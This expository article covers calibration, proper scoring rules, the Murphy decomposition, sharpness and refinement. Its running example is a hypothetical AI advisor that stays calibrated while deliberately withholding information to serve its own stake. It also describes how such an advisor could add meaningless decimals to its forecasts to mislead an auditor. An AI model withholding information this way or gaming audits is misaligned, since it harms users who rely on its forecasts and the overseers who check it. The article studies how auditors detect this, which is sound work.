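# Sharpness, refinement and proper scoring rules as checks on information an AI advisor withholds

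## Calibration, scoring rules and the advisor who says less than it knows

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. A single forecast is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster therefore requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for doing this, and economists, statisticians and computer scientists have since adopted them.

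A record of forecasts and outcomes can be used to check whether the probabilities match the frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and whether the forecasts are informative. A forecaster can do perfectly on the first check and badly on the second, and can do so on purpose. This matters when the forecaster is an AI system with a stake in what people do with its forecasts. We call such a system the advisor, and whoever checks its forecasts against outcomes the auditor.

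### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $p$, the event happens in a share $p$ of them. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the standard illustration: of the events that the forecaster puts at 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as

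$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the forecaster uses,}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $p(x)$ is the forecast for a case with features $x$.

Real records are finite, so an auditor has to allow some error. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, use a test that groups days by forecast, measures the gap between each forecast and how often the event occurred on those days, and averages the gaps, weighted by number of days. The forecaster passes if the average stays within a set margin. They illustrate the test with ten days of weather, where each day has a 0.8 probability of repeating the previous day's weather. A truthful forecaster gives rain an 80% chance after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. It rains on four of the five 80% days and one of the five 20% days, so the forecasts match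 the frequencies exactly. A vaguer forecaster uses only 60% and 40%. It rains on three of the five 60% days and two of the five 40% days, so these forecasts also match exactly. An overconfident forecaster uses 100% and 0%, and fails because one of the 100% days was dry.

The vague forecaster therefore passes the calibration test as well as the truthful one. An even vaguer forecaster, who always gives the base rate (the share of all cases in which the event happens), is also perfectly calibrated. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that a forecast that uses all the available evidence and one that ignores it both meet the definition of calibration. A forecaster doesn't even need to know the base rate in advance. Jain and Perchet build on a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who showed that a forecaster with no knowledge of the process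 behind the outcomes can stay calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything.

### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Calibration is still useful because people can act on calibrated numbers without second-guessing them. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so carrying it is better whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

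A user who has only a calibrated forecast should keep the same threshold, even if the forecast falls short of the best possible one. Suppose the forecast is 20% on a group of days. The user can't tell these days apart, so any rule that looks only at the forecast must treat them all alike. It rains on 20% of them, so the best single choice for the group is the one that would be right if each day really had a 20% chance of rain. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast value and any other set of losses. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse: if taking the forecasts at face value is the best rule for every decision problem, the forecaster is calibrated. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out that when the forecast is calibrated, the user's average loss equals the loss the forecast led them to expect.

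The guarantee is weak because it covers only a user who "looks only at the forecast". Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 blog post on calibration and decision-making, remarks that with this restriction the result borders on tautology. A doctor who has talked to the patient may have information the model lacks, and then following the model's number may not be the best policy, even if the model is well calibrated. The guarantee also doesn't compare forecasters. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% while another puts it at 30%, without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. A user can safely act on either forecast, though one forecaster may serve the user far better than the other.

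### Proper scoring rules

To compare forecasters, an auditor needs a score. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number, here a loss, so that smaller is better. (Some of the literature has it the other way round: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards.)

A carelessly chosen score does damage. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained from inside the US Weather Bureau that forecasters could end up "playing the system", forecasting whatever the score favoured in place of what they thought would happen. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected loss of a forecaster who announces $P$ when the outcome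 really follows $Q$. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. In words, no announcement does better on average than the actual probability, and under a strictly proper rule every other announcement does worse.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, $(p-y)^2$, averaged over cases. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the version used here.) Suppose the event really has probability $q$ and the forecaster announces $p$. The expected score is

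$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, and the second doesn't depend on the announcement, so announcing the true probability is the unique best choice.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, because the expected loss $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$ reaches its minimum at $p = q$. It penalizes false certainty much more severely than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens takes a Brier loss of 1 and an infinite logarithmic loss.

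Scores measure differences between forecasters that calibration misses. In the ten-day weather example, the average Brier scores (own calculation) are 0.16 for the truthful forecaster, 0.24 for the vague one and 0.20 for the overconfident one. The overconfident forecaster failed the calibration test but scores better than the vague one, who passed it and barely improves on the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Brier had already warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often each forecast was used, and the most useful ones are generally near the extremes.

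Propriety assumes a forecaster who cares only about the score. An advisor that believes 5% and announces 15% adds, by the algebra above, $(0.15-0.05)^2 = 0.01$ to its expected Brier loss on that day. If the advisor values what it gains from the announcement more than that, a proper score won't prevent the misreport.

### The running example

Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gives users a daily probability that a market will be High rather than Low. The market keeps yesterday's state with probability 0.95. The platform knows this and knows yesterday's state, so each day it knows whether the chance of High is 5% or 95%. Over time, each of these occurs on half the days, so the base rate of High is 50%.

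The platform benefits from its reputation, which improves with more extreme forecasts, and from the time users spend on it, which is longest when the forecasts leave them unsure. For suitable weights on the two, its best calibrated strategy is to announce 15% or 85%, half the time each, when it knows the chance of High is 5% or 95%. It does this by randomly mixing some days of one kind in with the other. High then happens on 15% of the days marked 15% and on 85% of the days marked 85%, so the platform passes an auditor's calibration test, as it would if it announced 50% every day.

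To show the effect of the vagueness, the table compares the three ways of forecasting for two kinds of user (own calculations). One user backs whichever state looks more likely. The other loses 0.1 by taking precautions when Low comes and 0.9 by taking none when High comes, as in the umbrella example with High in place of rain.

| Announcements | Calibrated? | Wrong calls, backing the likelier state | Average loss at the umbrella costs | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
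|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | yes | 5% | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 15% or 85% | yes | 15% | 0.050 | 0.1275 | 0.423 |
| always 50% | yes | 50% | 0.050 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

With the announced forecasts, the user who backs the likelier state makes three times as many errors as they would with the advisor's full knowledge, but still far fewer than with the base rate alone. The cautious user gains nothing from the forecasts. Both 15% and 85% are above the threshold of 0.1, so this user takes precautions every day, as they would with no forecast, and loses twice as much as they would with the advisor's full knowledge. They would never notice this from their own accounts, because their loss matches what the forecasts implied.

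### What the auditor wants to know

The auditor has the advisor's forecast and the outcome for each day, and may also have forecasts for the same days from other people or models. The auditor doesn't know the true chance on any day or what the advisor knew. The question is how much the auditor can learn from these records about the gap between the best forecast the advisor could have given and the one it gave. That gap is the withheld information, and in the example its Brier score value is 0.1275 − 0.0475 = 0.08.

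An auditor who already knew the 0.0475 could do the subtraction and go home. The 0.1275 on its own settles very little. As Gopalan and Hu observe about squared loss in general, a high figure may mean that the outcomes really are that random, or that they follow a pattern too complicated for the forecasting method to capture. With an advisor that has its own stake, there is the further possibility that it captured the pattern and kept it back. (In so simple a market the auditor could sort the days by yesterday's state and find the 95% without help. Yesterday's state is best read as a stand-in for whatever evidence the advisor has and the auditor lacks.)

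An advisor can forecast poorly because it lacks information, reports its information badly, or withholds it. In all three cases, it can announce 15% half the time and 85% the other half.

**The advisor does not know.** Suppose its data feed gets yesterday's state wrong, at random, one day in nine. When the feed shows High, the chance of High today is $\frac{8}{9}\times 0.95 + \frac{1}{9}\times 0.05 = 0.85$, and when it shows Low, the chance is 0.15. An advisor that forecasts 85% and 15% in these cases has withheld nothing, because those are the best forecasts it can make from the feed.

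**The advisor knows but reports badly.** The feed is perfect, but the advisor writes 15% whenever it means 5%, and 85% whenever it means 95%. The calibration test easily detects this, since High occurs on only 5% of the days marked 15%. The error is also easy to repair, because the reports still contain all the information, and after enough days a user learns to read 15% as 5% and 85% as 95%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) has a similar case, in which forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to actual probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

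**The advisor knows and withholds.** The feed is perfect again, but the advisor itself picks one day in nine at random and treats it as the opposite kind. It then announces 15% for every day it treats as a 5% day and 85% for every day it treats as a 95% day. It is calibrated, and relabelling its forecasts recovers nothing, because a day marked 15% may be either a real 5% day or a 95% day that the advisor switched.

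In practice, an advisor that rounds every forecast to 20%, 50% or 80% out of habit also destroys information, and its record can look just like that of one that withholds information deliberately. The rounding loses the same amount of information whatever the reason for it. To call the loss deliberate, an auditor needs evidence about the reason, for instance that the rounding gets coarser when the advisor has more to gain from it.

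The advisor with the faulty feed is the harder comparison because its whole sequence of forecasts and outcomes follows exactly the same probability law as the withholder's (own calculation). The two differ only in whether the random error enters in the feed or in the advisor, so no statistic computed from forecasts and outcomes alone can separate them, however many days the auditor collects. A rival who announced 5% and 95% on the same days and stayed calibrated would show that better forecasts were possible, but whether this advisor could have made them would still depend on what its feed contained.

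## How a proper score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The overconfident forecaster in the ten-day weather example failed the calibration test but still had a better Brier score than the vague forecaster, who passed it. This can happen because the Brier score adds a penalty for probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies to a penalty for forecasts that don't distinguish one day from another. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to compute each penalty from the same record. Later researchers extended the result to every strictly proper score.

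### Splitting the Brier score

We group a record of $N$ days by forecast. The forecaster uses the value $p_k$ on $n_k$ of the days, and the event happens on a share $f_k$ of those. The base rate over all $N$ days is $\bar y$.

Within one group, a share $f_k$ of the days has squared error $(1-p_k)^2$ and the rest have $p_k^2$. The average for the group is

$$f_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-f_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k).$$

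This is the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency $f_k$ in place of the true probability. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the days, gives

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-f_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} f_k(1-f_k).$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the refinement loss, which is the score the forecaster would have received if each forecast had equalled the observed frequency of the event in the cases where that forecast was given.

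The last step compares the refinement loss with the score of someone who always announces the base rate. The weighted average of the $f_k$ is $\bar y$, so the weighted average of their squares is $\bar y^2$ plus their variance. Therefore

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} f_k(1-f_k) = \bar y(1-\bar y) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2,$$

and the whole score is

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

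Calibration error and resolution are never negative, but calibration error makes the score worse and resolution makes it better. Resolution is zero if the event happens equally often whatever the forecast value. It reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty, if the event either always or never happens among cases with the same forecast value.

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so the forecaster can't change it. But it differs between events, which makes comparing raw Brier scores across them misleading. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and always gives 1% to an event that happens 1% of the time scores 0.0099 (own calculation), far better than the truthful advisor in the market example.

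Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* reaches the same terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts; the recalibrated forecasts, in which the frequency $f_k$ replaces each forecast $p_k$; and the base rate on every day. Calibration error is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, which is what a user would gain by recalibrating the forecasts. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, which is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on knowing only the base rate.

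### The market advisor's score, term by term

In the market example, the base rate of High is 50%, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The table shows five ways the advisor could forecast (own calculations).

| What the advisor announces | Calibration error | Resolution | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95%, truthfully | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 0% for every 5% day, 100% for every 95% day | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
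| 15% for every 5% day, 85% for every 95% day | 0.0100 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
| 15% or 85%, after mixing the two kinds of day | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The truthful forecasts have event frequencies of 0.05 and 0.95, each 0.45 from the base rate of 0.5, so their resolution is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. Mixing the days moves the frequencies to 0.15 and 0.85, each 0.35 from the base rate, which lowers the resolution to $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. The difference of 0.08 measures the withheld information.

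The advisor that rounds to 0% and 100% has a calibration error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so it fails a strict enough calibration test, while the advisor that mixes the days passes any such test. Yet the rounding advisor's Brier score is less than half that of the mixing advisor. The Brier score can penalize mixing more than severe mislabeling. An advisor that forecast 33% for every 5% day and 67% for every 95% day would still score 0.126, slightly better than the mixing advisor's 0.1275 (own calculation).

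The terms also distinguish the two advisors that announce 15% and 85%. The one that mislabels its days scores worse only because of calibration error, while the one that mixes them scores worse only because of lost resolution.

### Any strictly proper score

The same split works for other scores once two quantities replace the squares. In section 1's notation, $S(p,q)$ is the expected loss from announcing $p$ when the event has probability $q$. The entropy of the score is the expected loss of a forecaster who announces the true probability,

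$$e(q) = S(q,q),$$

and the divergence is the extra expected loss from announcing something else,

$$d(p,q) = S(p,q) - S(q,q).$$

A score is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper when it is also zero only at $p=q$. For the Brier score the entropy is $q(1-q)$ and the divergence is $(p-q)^2$. For the logarithmic score the entropy is $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$, the usual Shannon entropy of information theory, and the divergence is

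$$d(p,q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A divergence need not be symmetric. Announcing 5% for something that never happens costs 0.051 in expected logarithmic loss. Announcing 0% for something with a 5% chance costs infinitely much.

The derivation again starts by sorting the days by forecast. On days with forecast $p$ and event frequency $f$, the average loss is $S(p,f)$, which by definition equals $e(f) + d(p,f)$. Averaging over all the days gives

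$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[e(f)] + \mathbb{E}[d(p,f)].$$

These are the refinement loss and the calibration error. Now consider someone who announces $\bar y$ every day. In the group with frequency $f$, this person's average loss is $S(\bar y,f) = e(f) + d(\bar y,f)$. Over all the days it must come to $e(\bar y)$, because for a fixed announcement the expected loss is linear in the frequency, and the frequencies average to $\bar y$. So $\mathbb{E}[e(f)] = e(\bar y) - \mathbb{E}[d(\bar y,f)]$, and

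$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,f)]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\bar y,f)]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{e(\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves the two-part version, calibration plus refinement, for any proper score on a binary event. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2009) derives the three-term version for any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine. With more than two outcomes, $p$, $f$ and $\bar y$ become lists of probabilities, and the steps stay the same.

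DeGroot and Fienberg also consider a user who knows how often the event follows each announced value but has no other information about the weather. The user may replace each forecast with any number, or pick a replacement at random. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the best policy is to replace each forecast with how often the event follows it. This removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement part unchanged. The user cannot restore resolution that the advisor has removed by working with the forecasts alone.

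Under the logarithmic score, the uncertainty in the market example is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the unit of information when the logarithm is natural. The other terms are as follows (own calculations).

| What the advisor announces | Calibration error | Resolution | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95%, truthfully | 0 | 0.495 | 0.199 |
| 0% for every 5% day, 100% for every 95% day | infinite | 0.495 | infinite |
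| 15% for every 5% day, 85% for every 95% day | 0.051 | 0.495 | 0.249 |
| 15% or 85%, after mixing the two kinds of day | 0 | 0.270 | 0.423 |
| always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Mixing the days lowers resolution by 0.224 nats under the log score, which is 45% of the resolution the advisor could have had. The loss is 40% under the Brier score, so the size of a shortfall depends somewhat on the score, even when both scores show one.

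The choice of score matters far more for the advisor that rounds to 0% and 100%. It beats the coarse advisor on the Brier score but loses by an infinite margin on the logarithmic score, even though its forecasts contain all the information in the coarse ones and more. Bröcker warns more generally that total scores may rank miscalibrated forecasts in either order, because one forecaster's poor calibration can outweigh another's poor resolution. An auditor looking for withheld information should therefore compare resolution or refinement loss, and treat calibration error as a separate problem that is easier to fix.

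### Names for the terms

The literature has several names for each term, and some of them are misleading. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", so a forecaster with a large reliability term is unreliable. Waghmare and Ziegel call it "miscalibration" and call resolution "discrimination". Bröcker notes that some authors call resolution the "sharpness" term, which is easy to confuse with sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. In that other sense, a forecaster who announces 0% or 100% every day is as sharp as possible, regardless of the outcomes.

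"Refinement" is the most confusing term, because a larger value is better in some papers and worse in others. DeGroot and Fienberg treat scores as rewards, so their refinement part is larger for a better forecaster. Foster and Hart (2022) treat scores as losses and split the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. Their refinement score is the same as the refinement loss in the tables above, so smaller is better.

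Foster and Hart use the split to argue that anyone trying to identify expertise should test forecasters by the Brier score, since forecasters can get a good calibration score without expertise.

### Estimating the terms from a finite record

All these figures are long-run averages. An auditor has a limited number of days, and the split is harder to estimate than the score.

Murphy's formula needs several days for each forecast value. An advisor that announces 14.2% one day and 15.7% the next may never use the same number twice. If the auditor gave each number its own group, every group would contain one day and have a frequency of 0 or 1. The refinement loss would then be zero, as though the advisor had known every outcome in advance. The usual remedy is to group nearby forecasts into bins, but the result then depends on how the bins are chosen.

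Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. They merge its ten bins into five and then into two. The estimated resolution is about 0.055 with ten bins, 0.053 with five and 0.041 with two (own calculation from their table). Merging bins can never raise the estimate, because it averages away differences between the bins' observed frequencies, some of which are real and some due to chance.

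Binning also stops the terms from adding up exactly to the score, because the usual formula replaces the forecasts actually issued with the average forecast in each bin. Siegert avoids this by taking the differences between the three scores directly. His example uses forecasts of whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the one before. The mismatch is tiny there, and the method of recalibration matters more. Recalibrating with five bins gives a resolution of 0.125 and a calibration error of 0.022, while fitting a smooth logistic curve to the same cases gives 0.113 and 0.010.

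In small samples, estimated resolution is also too high on average. Consider an advisor that knows nothing and picks one of $K$ numbers at random each day. The event is equally likely whatever it announces, so its true resolution is zero. In a finite record the frequencies behind the $K$ numbers will still differ by chance, and the formula squares the differences and adds them up. If the days are independent, the estimated resolution is on average (own calculation)

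$$\frac{(K-1)\,\bar y(1-\bar y)}{N},$$

with $\bar y$ here standing for the true base rate. With ten numbers, 100 days and a base rate of 50%, that is 0.0225, almost a fifth of the coarse advisor's genuine 0.1225. With 1,000 days it falls to 0.00225.

Chance inflates the estimated calibration error as well. Over 100 independent days, a perfectly calibrated advisor announcing 15% or 85% would show an estimated calibration error of about 0.0026 on average (own calculation). The advisor that rounds to 0% and 100% has a true calibration error of 0.0025, so the auditor couldn't use the estimate from 100 days to tell a calibrated advisor from a miscalibrated one. The Brier score itself has no such bias, because the errors in its separate terms cancel in the total.

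The bias in resolution can hide withholding from an auditor, because a short record makes forecasts look more informative than they are. If the auditor uses narrow bins, an advisor can increase the bias by adding meaningless decimals to its forecasts. The auditor can guard against this by estimating the frequencies on part of the record and scoring the relabelled forecasts on the rest, since differences that arose by luck in one part will usually not recur in the other.

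### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how much the choice of bins can change a plot of observed frequencies against forecasts. For the same set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, plots with nine, ten and eleven equal bins look drastically different. Their alternative, CORP, doesn't require anyone to choose the number of bins. It uses isotonic regression, which fits the frequencies assuming only that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast goes up.

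The method sorts the days from the lowest forecast to the highest and starts with each day's outcome as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups of days and gives both their combined frequency. It repeats this until the estimates never fall. Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The 1 at 20% comes before the 0 at 40%, so those days merge and both get 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

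The terms are then score differences, as in Siegert's derivation. In this example the issued forecasts score 0.202, the recalibrated forecasts score 0.100, and the base rate of 60% scores 0.240. Miscalibration is $0.202-0.100 = 0.102$ and discrimination is $0.240-0.100 = 0.140$, so $0.102-0.140+0.240$ equals the issued forecasts' score of 0.202 (own calculations). Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for every proper score the terms add up exactly and are never negative. For the Brier score, the terms equal Murphy's whenever the forecaster uses a limited set of values and the observed frequencies don't fall as the forecasts rise.

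They apply the method to 86 daily forecasts for Niamey from July to September 2016. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.244. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a 52-member ensemble, which they describe as world-leading, and it scored 0.266, worse than the base rate. The split shows that the ensemble's forecasts were still informative, with discrimination of 0.044, but miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed this. A statistically corrected version scored 0.232, with miscalibration cut to 0.018 but discrimination also lower, at 0.030. A simple statistical forecast built from past data did best, scoring 0.206 with miscalibration of 0.017 and discrimination of 0.056.

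The clearest of these findings is the raw ensemble's large miscalibration. The differences in discrimination are less certain, because isotonic regression is scored on the same outcomes it was fitted to. Over 86 independent days, forecasts unrelated to the rain would average a discrimination of about 0.011 (own calculation), which is about as large as the gap between the raw ensemble and the statistical forecast.

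The assumption that frequencies rise with forecasts is reasonable for a forecaster who is trying to be right, but an advisor with other aims could violate it. If the market advisor announced 95% on every 5% day and 5% on every 95% day, Murphy's formula would still give a resolution of 0.2025, since a user could recover the right probabilities by swapping the two numbers. CORP would merge all the days into one group and give a discrimination of zero (own calculation). Such an advisor would badly fail any calibration test, so it could hardly escape notice this way. But an auditor who sees high miscalibration should check the outcome frequencies behind each forecast value before concluding that the forecasts contain no information.

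### What the auditor can read from the terms

The auditor can establish from a long record of forecasts that the coarse advisor's calibration error is zero and its resolution is 0.1225. Someone who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.25, and the advisor's score is 49% lower.

Some of that may be information the user already had, because resolution is measured against the base rate. Siegert shows how much this can matter with forecasts of the summer temperature itself, using a score for numerical quantities. When he replaces the long-run distribution of temperatures as the baseline with a forecast based on the previous summer, the resolution term falls from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin. The forecasts being scored and their calibration term stay the same.

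The larger gap in the auditor's knowledge concerns the remaining refinement loss of 0.1275. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) sets the split into calibration and refinement loss beside a split into irreducible and epistemic loss. The irreducible loss is what a forecaster would still score after announcing the true probability given all the available evidence, and the epistemic loss is the rest. For the coarse advisor with a perfect feed, the irreducible loss is 0.0475 and the epistemic loss is 0.08, which comes from the information it withheld. For the advisor whose feed is wrong one day in nine, the best possible forecast from that feed has a loss of 0.1275, so the epistemic loss is zero. The two advisors have identical calibration error, resolution and uncertainty.

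Fernandes Machado and colleagues can compare forecasts with the true probabilities in their simulations because they generated the data. For real data sets, where nobody observes the true probabilities, they use an assumed distribution that stands in for expert opinion. An auditor could do the same for an advisor, but the estimate of what the advisor withheld would be only as good as the opinion about what the advisor could have known.

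## Sharpness and refinement as measures of how much a forecast tells

An auditor can compute sharpness from the forecasts alone, before the outcomes needed to compute resolution are known. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define sharpness as the concentration of the forecast distributions and recommend that forecasters maximise it subject to calibration.

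Gneiting and colleagues were writing about quantities such as wind speed, where a forecast is a whole distribution. A common check at the time was to find the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are right, the outcomes spread evenly over the percentiles. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed every time. One forecaster knew the mean. Another knew nothing about the particular case and always gave the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. A third, borrowed from the meteorologist Hamill, assigned each case at random to one of three student forecasters, all of them biased. All three forecasters passed the check almost perfectly. The first was sharper than the second, because its distributions had half the variance.

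### Sharpness of yes-or-no forecasts

With a binary event, a forecast of $p$ gives the outcome a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Sharp forecasts are therefore those near the extremes. Over a whole record,

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average forecast. For a given average, the forecasts are sharper the more they vary.

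For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts is exactly the Brier resolution. Resolution is the variance of the event frequencies behind the forecasts, and calibration means that each frequency equals its forecast. The Brier score is then

$$B = \bar y(1-\bar y) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

a relationship that Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, notes for forecasts of an average under squared error generally.

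Without calibration, the two quantities can come apart in either direction. The table shows this for the market advisor (own calculations).

| What the advisor announces | Variance of forecasts | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95%, truthfully | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 |
| 0% for every 5% day, 100% for every 95% day | 0.2500 | 0.2025 | 0.0500 |
| 33% for every 5% day, 67% for every 95% day | 0.0289 | 0.2025 | 0.1259 |
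| 15% or 85%, after mixing the two kinds of day | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0.1275 |
| 5% or 95%, after the same mixing | 0.2025 | 0.1225 | 0.1375 |
| 0% or 100%, by tossing a coin | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.5000 |

The advisor that mixes the days and then announces 5% or 95% exaggerates its confidence. Its forecasts are as sharp as the truthful ones, and nobody could tell the two sets apart without seeing the outcomes. A calibration test would detect the exaggeration, because the outcome is High after 15% of its 5% forecasts. The advisor that announces 33% and 67% understates its confidence. Its forecasts look vague, but anyone who relabels them can recover everything the truthful advisor knew.

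An auditor who has established that an advisor is calibrated can save effort by measuring sharpness instead of resolution. Pohle points out that resolution is hard to estimate when each forecast is a whole distribution, while sharpness is easy to compute. For binary forecasts this saves little effort, because the auditor needs the outcomes to test calibration anyway.

### The sharpness principle

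Besides recommending sharpness, Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a forecaster is as sharp as possible subject to calibration exactly when it is ideal, meaning that its forecast always equals the distribution that generates the outcome. They said they stated this sharpness principle "deliberately" loosely because they didn't know which kind of calibration it required. They distinguished several kinds for continuous quantities and found that none of the three main ones was enough alone.

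Pohle recounts that Pal published an incorrect proof of the principle in 2009, and that Tsyplakov proved a version of it in 2011. Tsyplakov's version requires that, among all the occasions on which the forecaster gives a certain distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For a binary event, this is calibration as defined in section 1. The principle then follows because the expected score of a calibrated forecaster equals $\mathbb{E}[e(p)]$, the average entropy of its forecasts, which depends only on the forecasts. If entropy is the measure of spread, the sharper of two calibrated forecasters therefore has the better score.

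Bröcker answers the conjecture differently. Under any strictly proper score, the recalibrated forecast from section 2 beats every other forecast based on the same announcements. The market advisor that announces 15% or 85% after mixing the days already meets this standard. It falls short of the ideal that Gneiting and colleagues had in mind, but an auditor would have to know how sharp the ideal forecasts are to show this.

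Pohle reports that Mitchell and Wallis questioned the principle's validity in 2011 and argued that the examples behind it lose their relevance in a proper time series, where an evaluator would also test whether the percentiles are independent from one day to the next. Drawing on Tsyplakov, Pohle replies that passing this stronger test shows that a forecaster is ideal only if the forecaster's information consists only of the past of the series being forecast. An advisor with other evidence could pass without using it. On this point the reply seems right, and it covers the kind of advisor that worries an auditor.

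Tsyplakov himself doubted that the principle had much practical use, because perfectly calibrated forecasts are hard to make. Pohle adds that forecasters often have to choose between using more information and staying calibrated. Suppose, as in the simulation above, that the outcome is a mean plus an unpredictable part, each with variance 1, and that the forecaster sees the mean only through noise with variance 1.5. Using the noisy reading as the forecast gives an expected squared error of 2.5, worse than the 2 from ignoring it. Shrinking the reading toward the long-run average restores calibration and lowers the error to 1.6 (own calculation from Pohle's formulas). A rule that covers only calibrated forecasts can't be used to compare using the raw reading with ignoring it. Pohle therefore proposes that forecasters minimise calibration error and maximise resolution together, which amounts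 to minimising the score.

### Refinement

Sharpness reduces a forecaster to one number. A stricter comparison asks whether one forecaster's announcements contain everything needed to imitate another's.

DeGroot and Fienberg call forecaster A sufficient for forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. The imitator may relabel, merge or randomise but may not look at the outcome. Let $g_A(a \mid y)$ be the share of cases with outcome $y$ in which A announces $a$, and define $g_B$ likewise. Then A is sufficient for B if there is a randomising rule $h(b \mid a)$, the same for both outcomes, such that

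$$g_B(b \mid y) = \sum_a h(b \mid a)\, g_A(a \mid y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

In the market example, the truthful advisor is sufficient for the coarse one. An imitator could take the truthful forecasts, switch a random one in nine between 5% and 95%, as the coarse advisor does with its days, and then replace every 5% with 15% and every 95% with 85%. No such rule can reproduce the truthful advisor's forecasts from the coarse advisor's.

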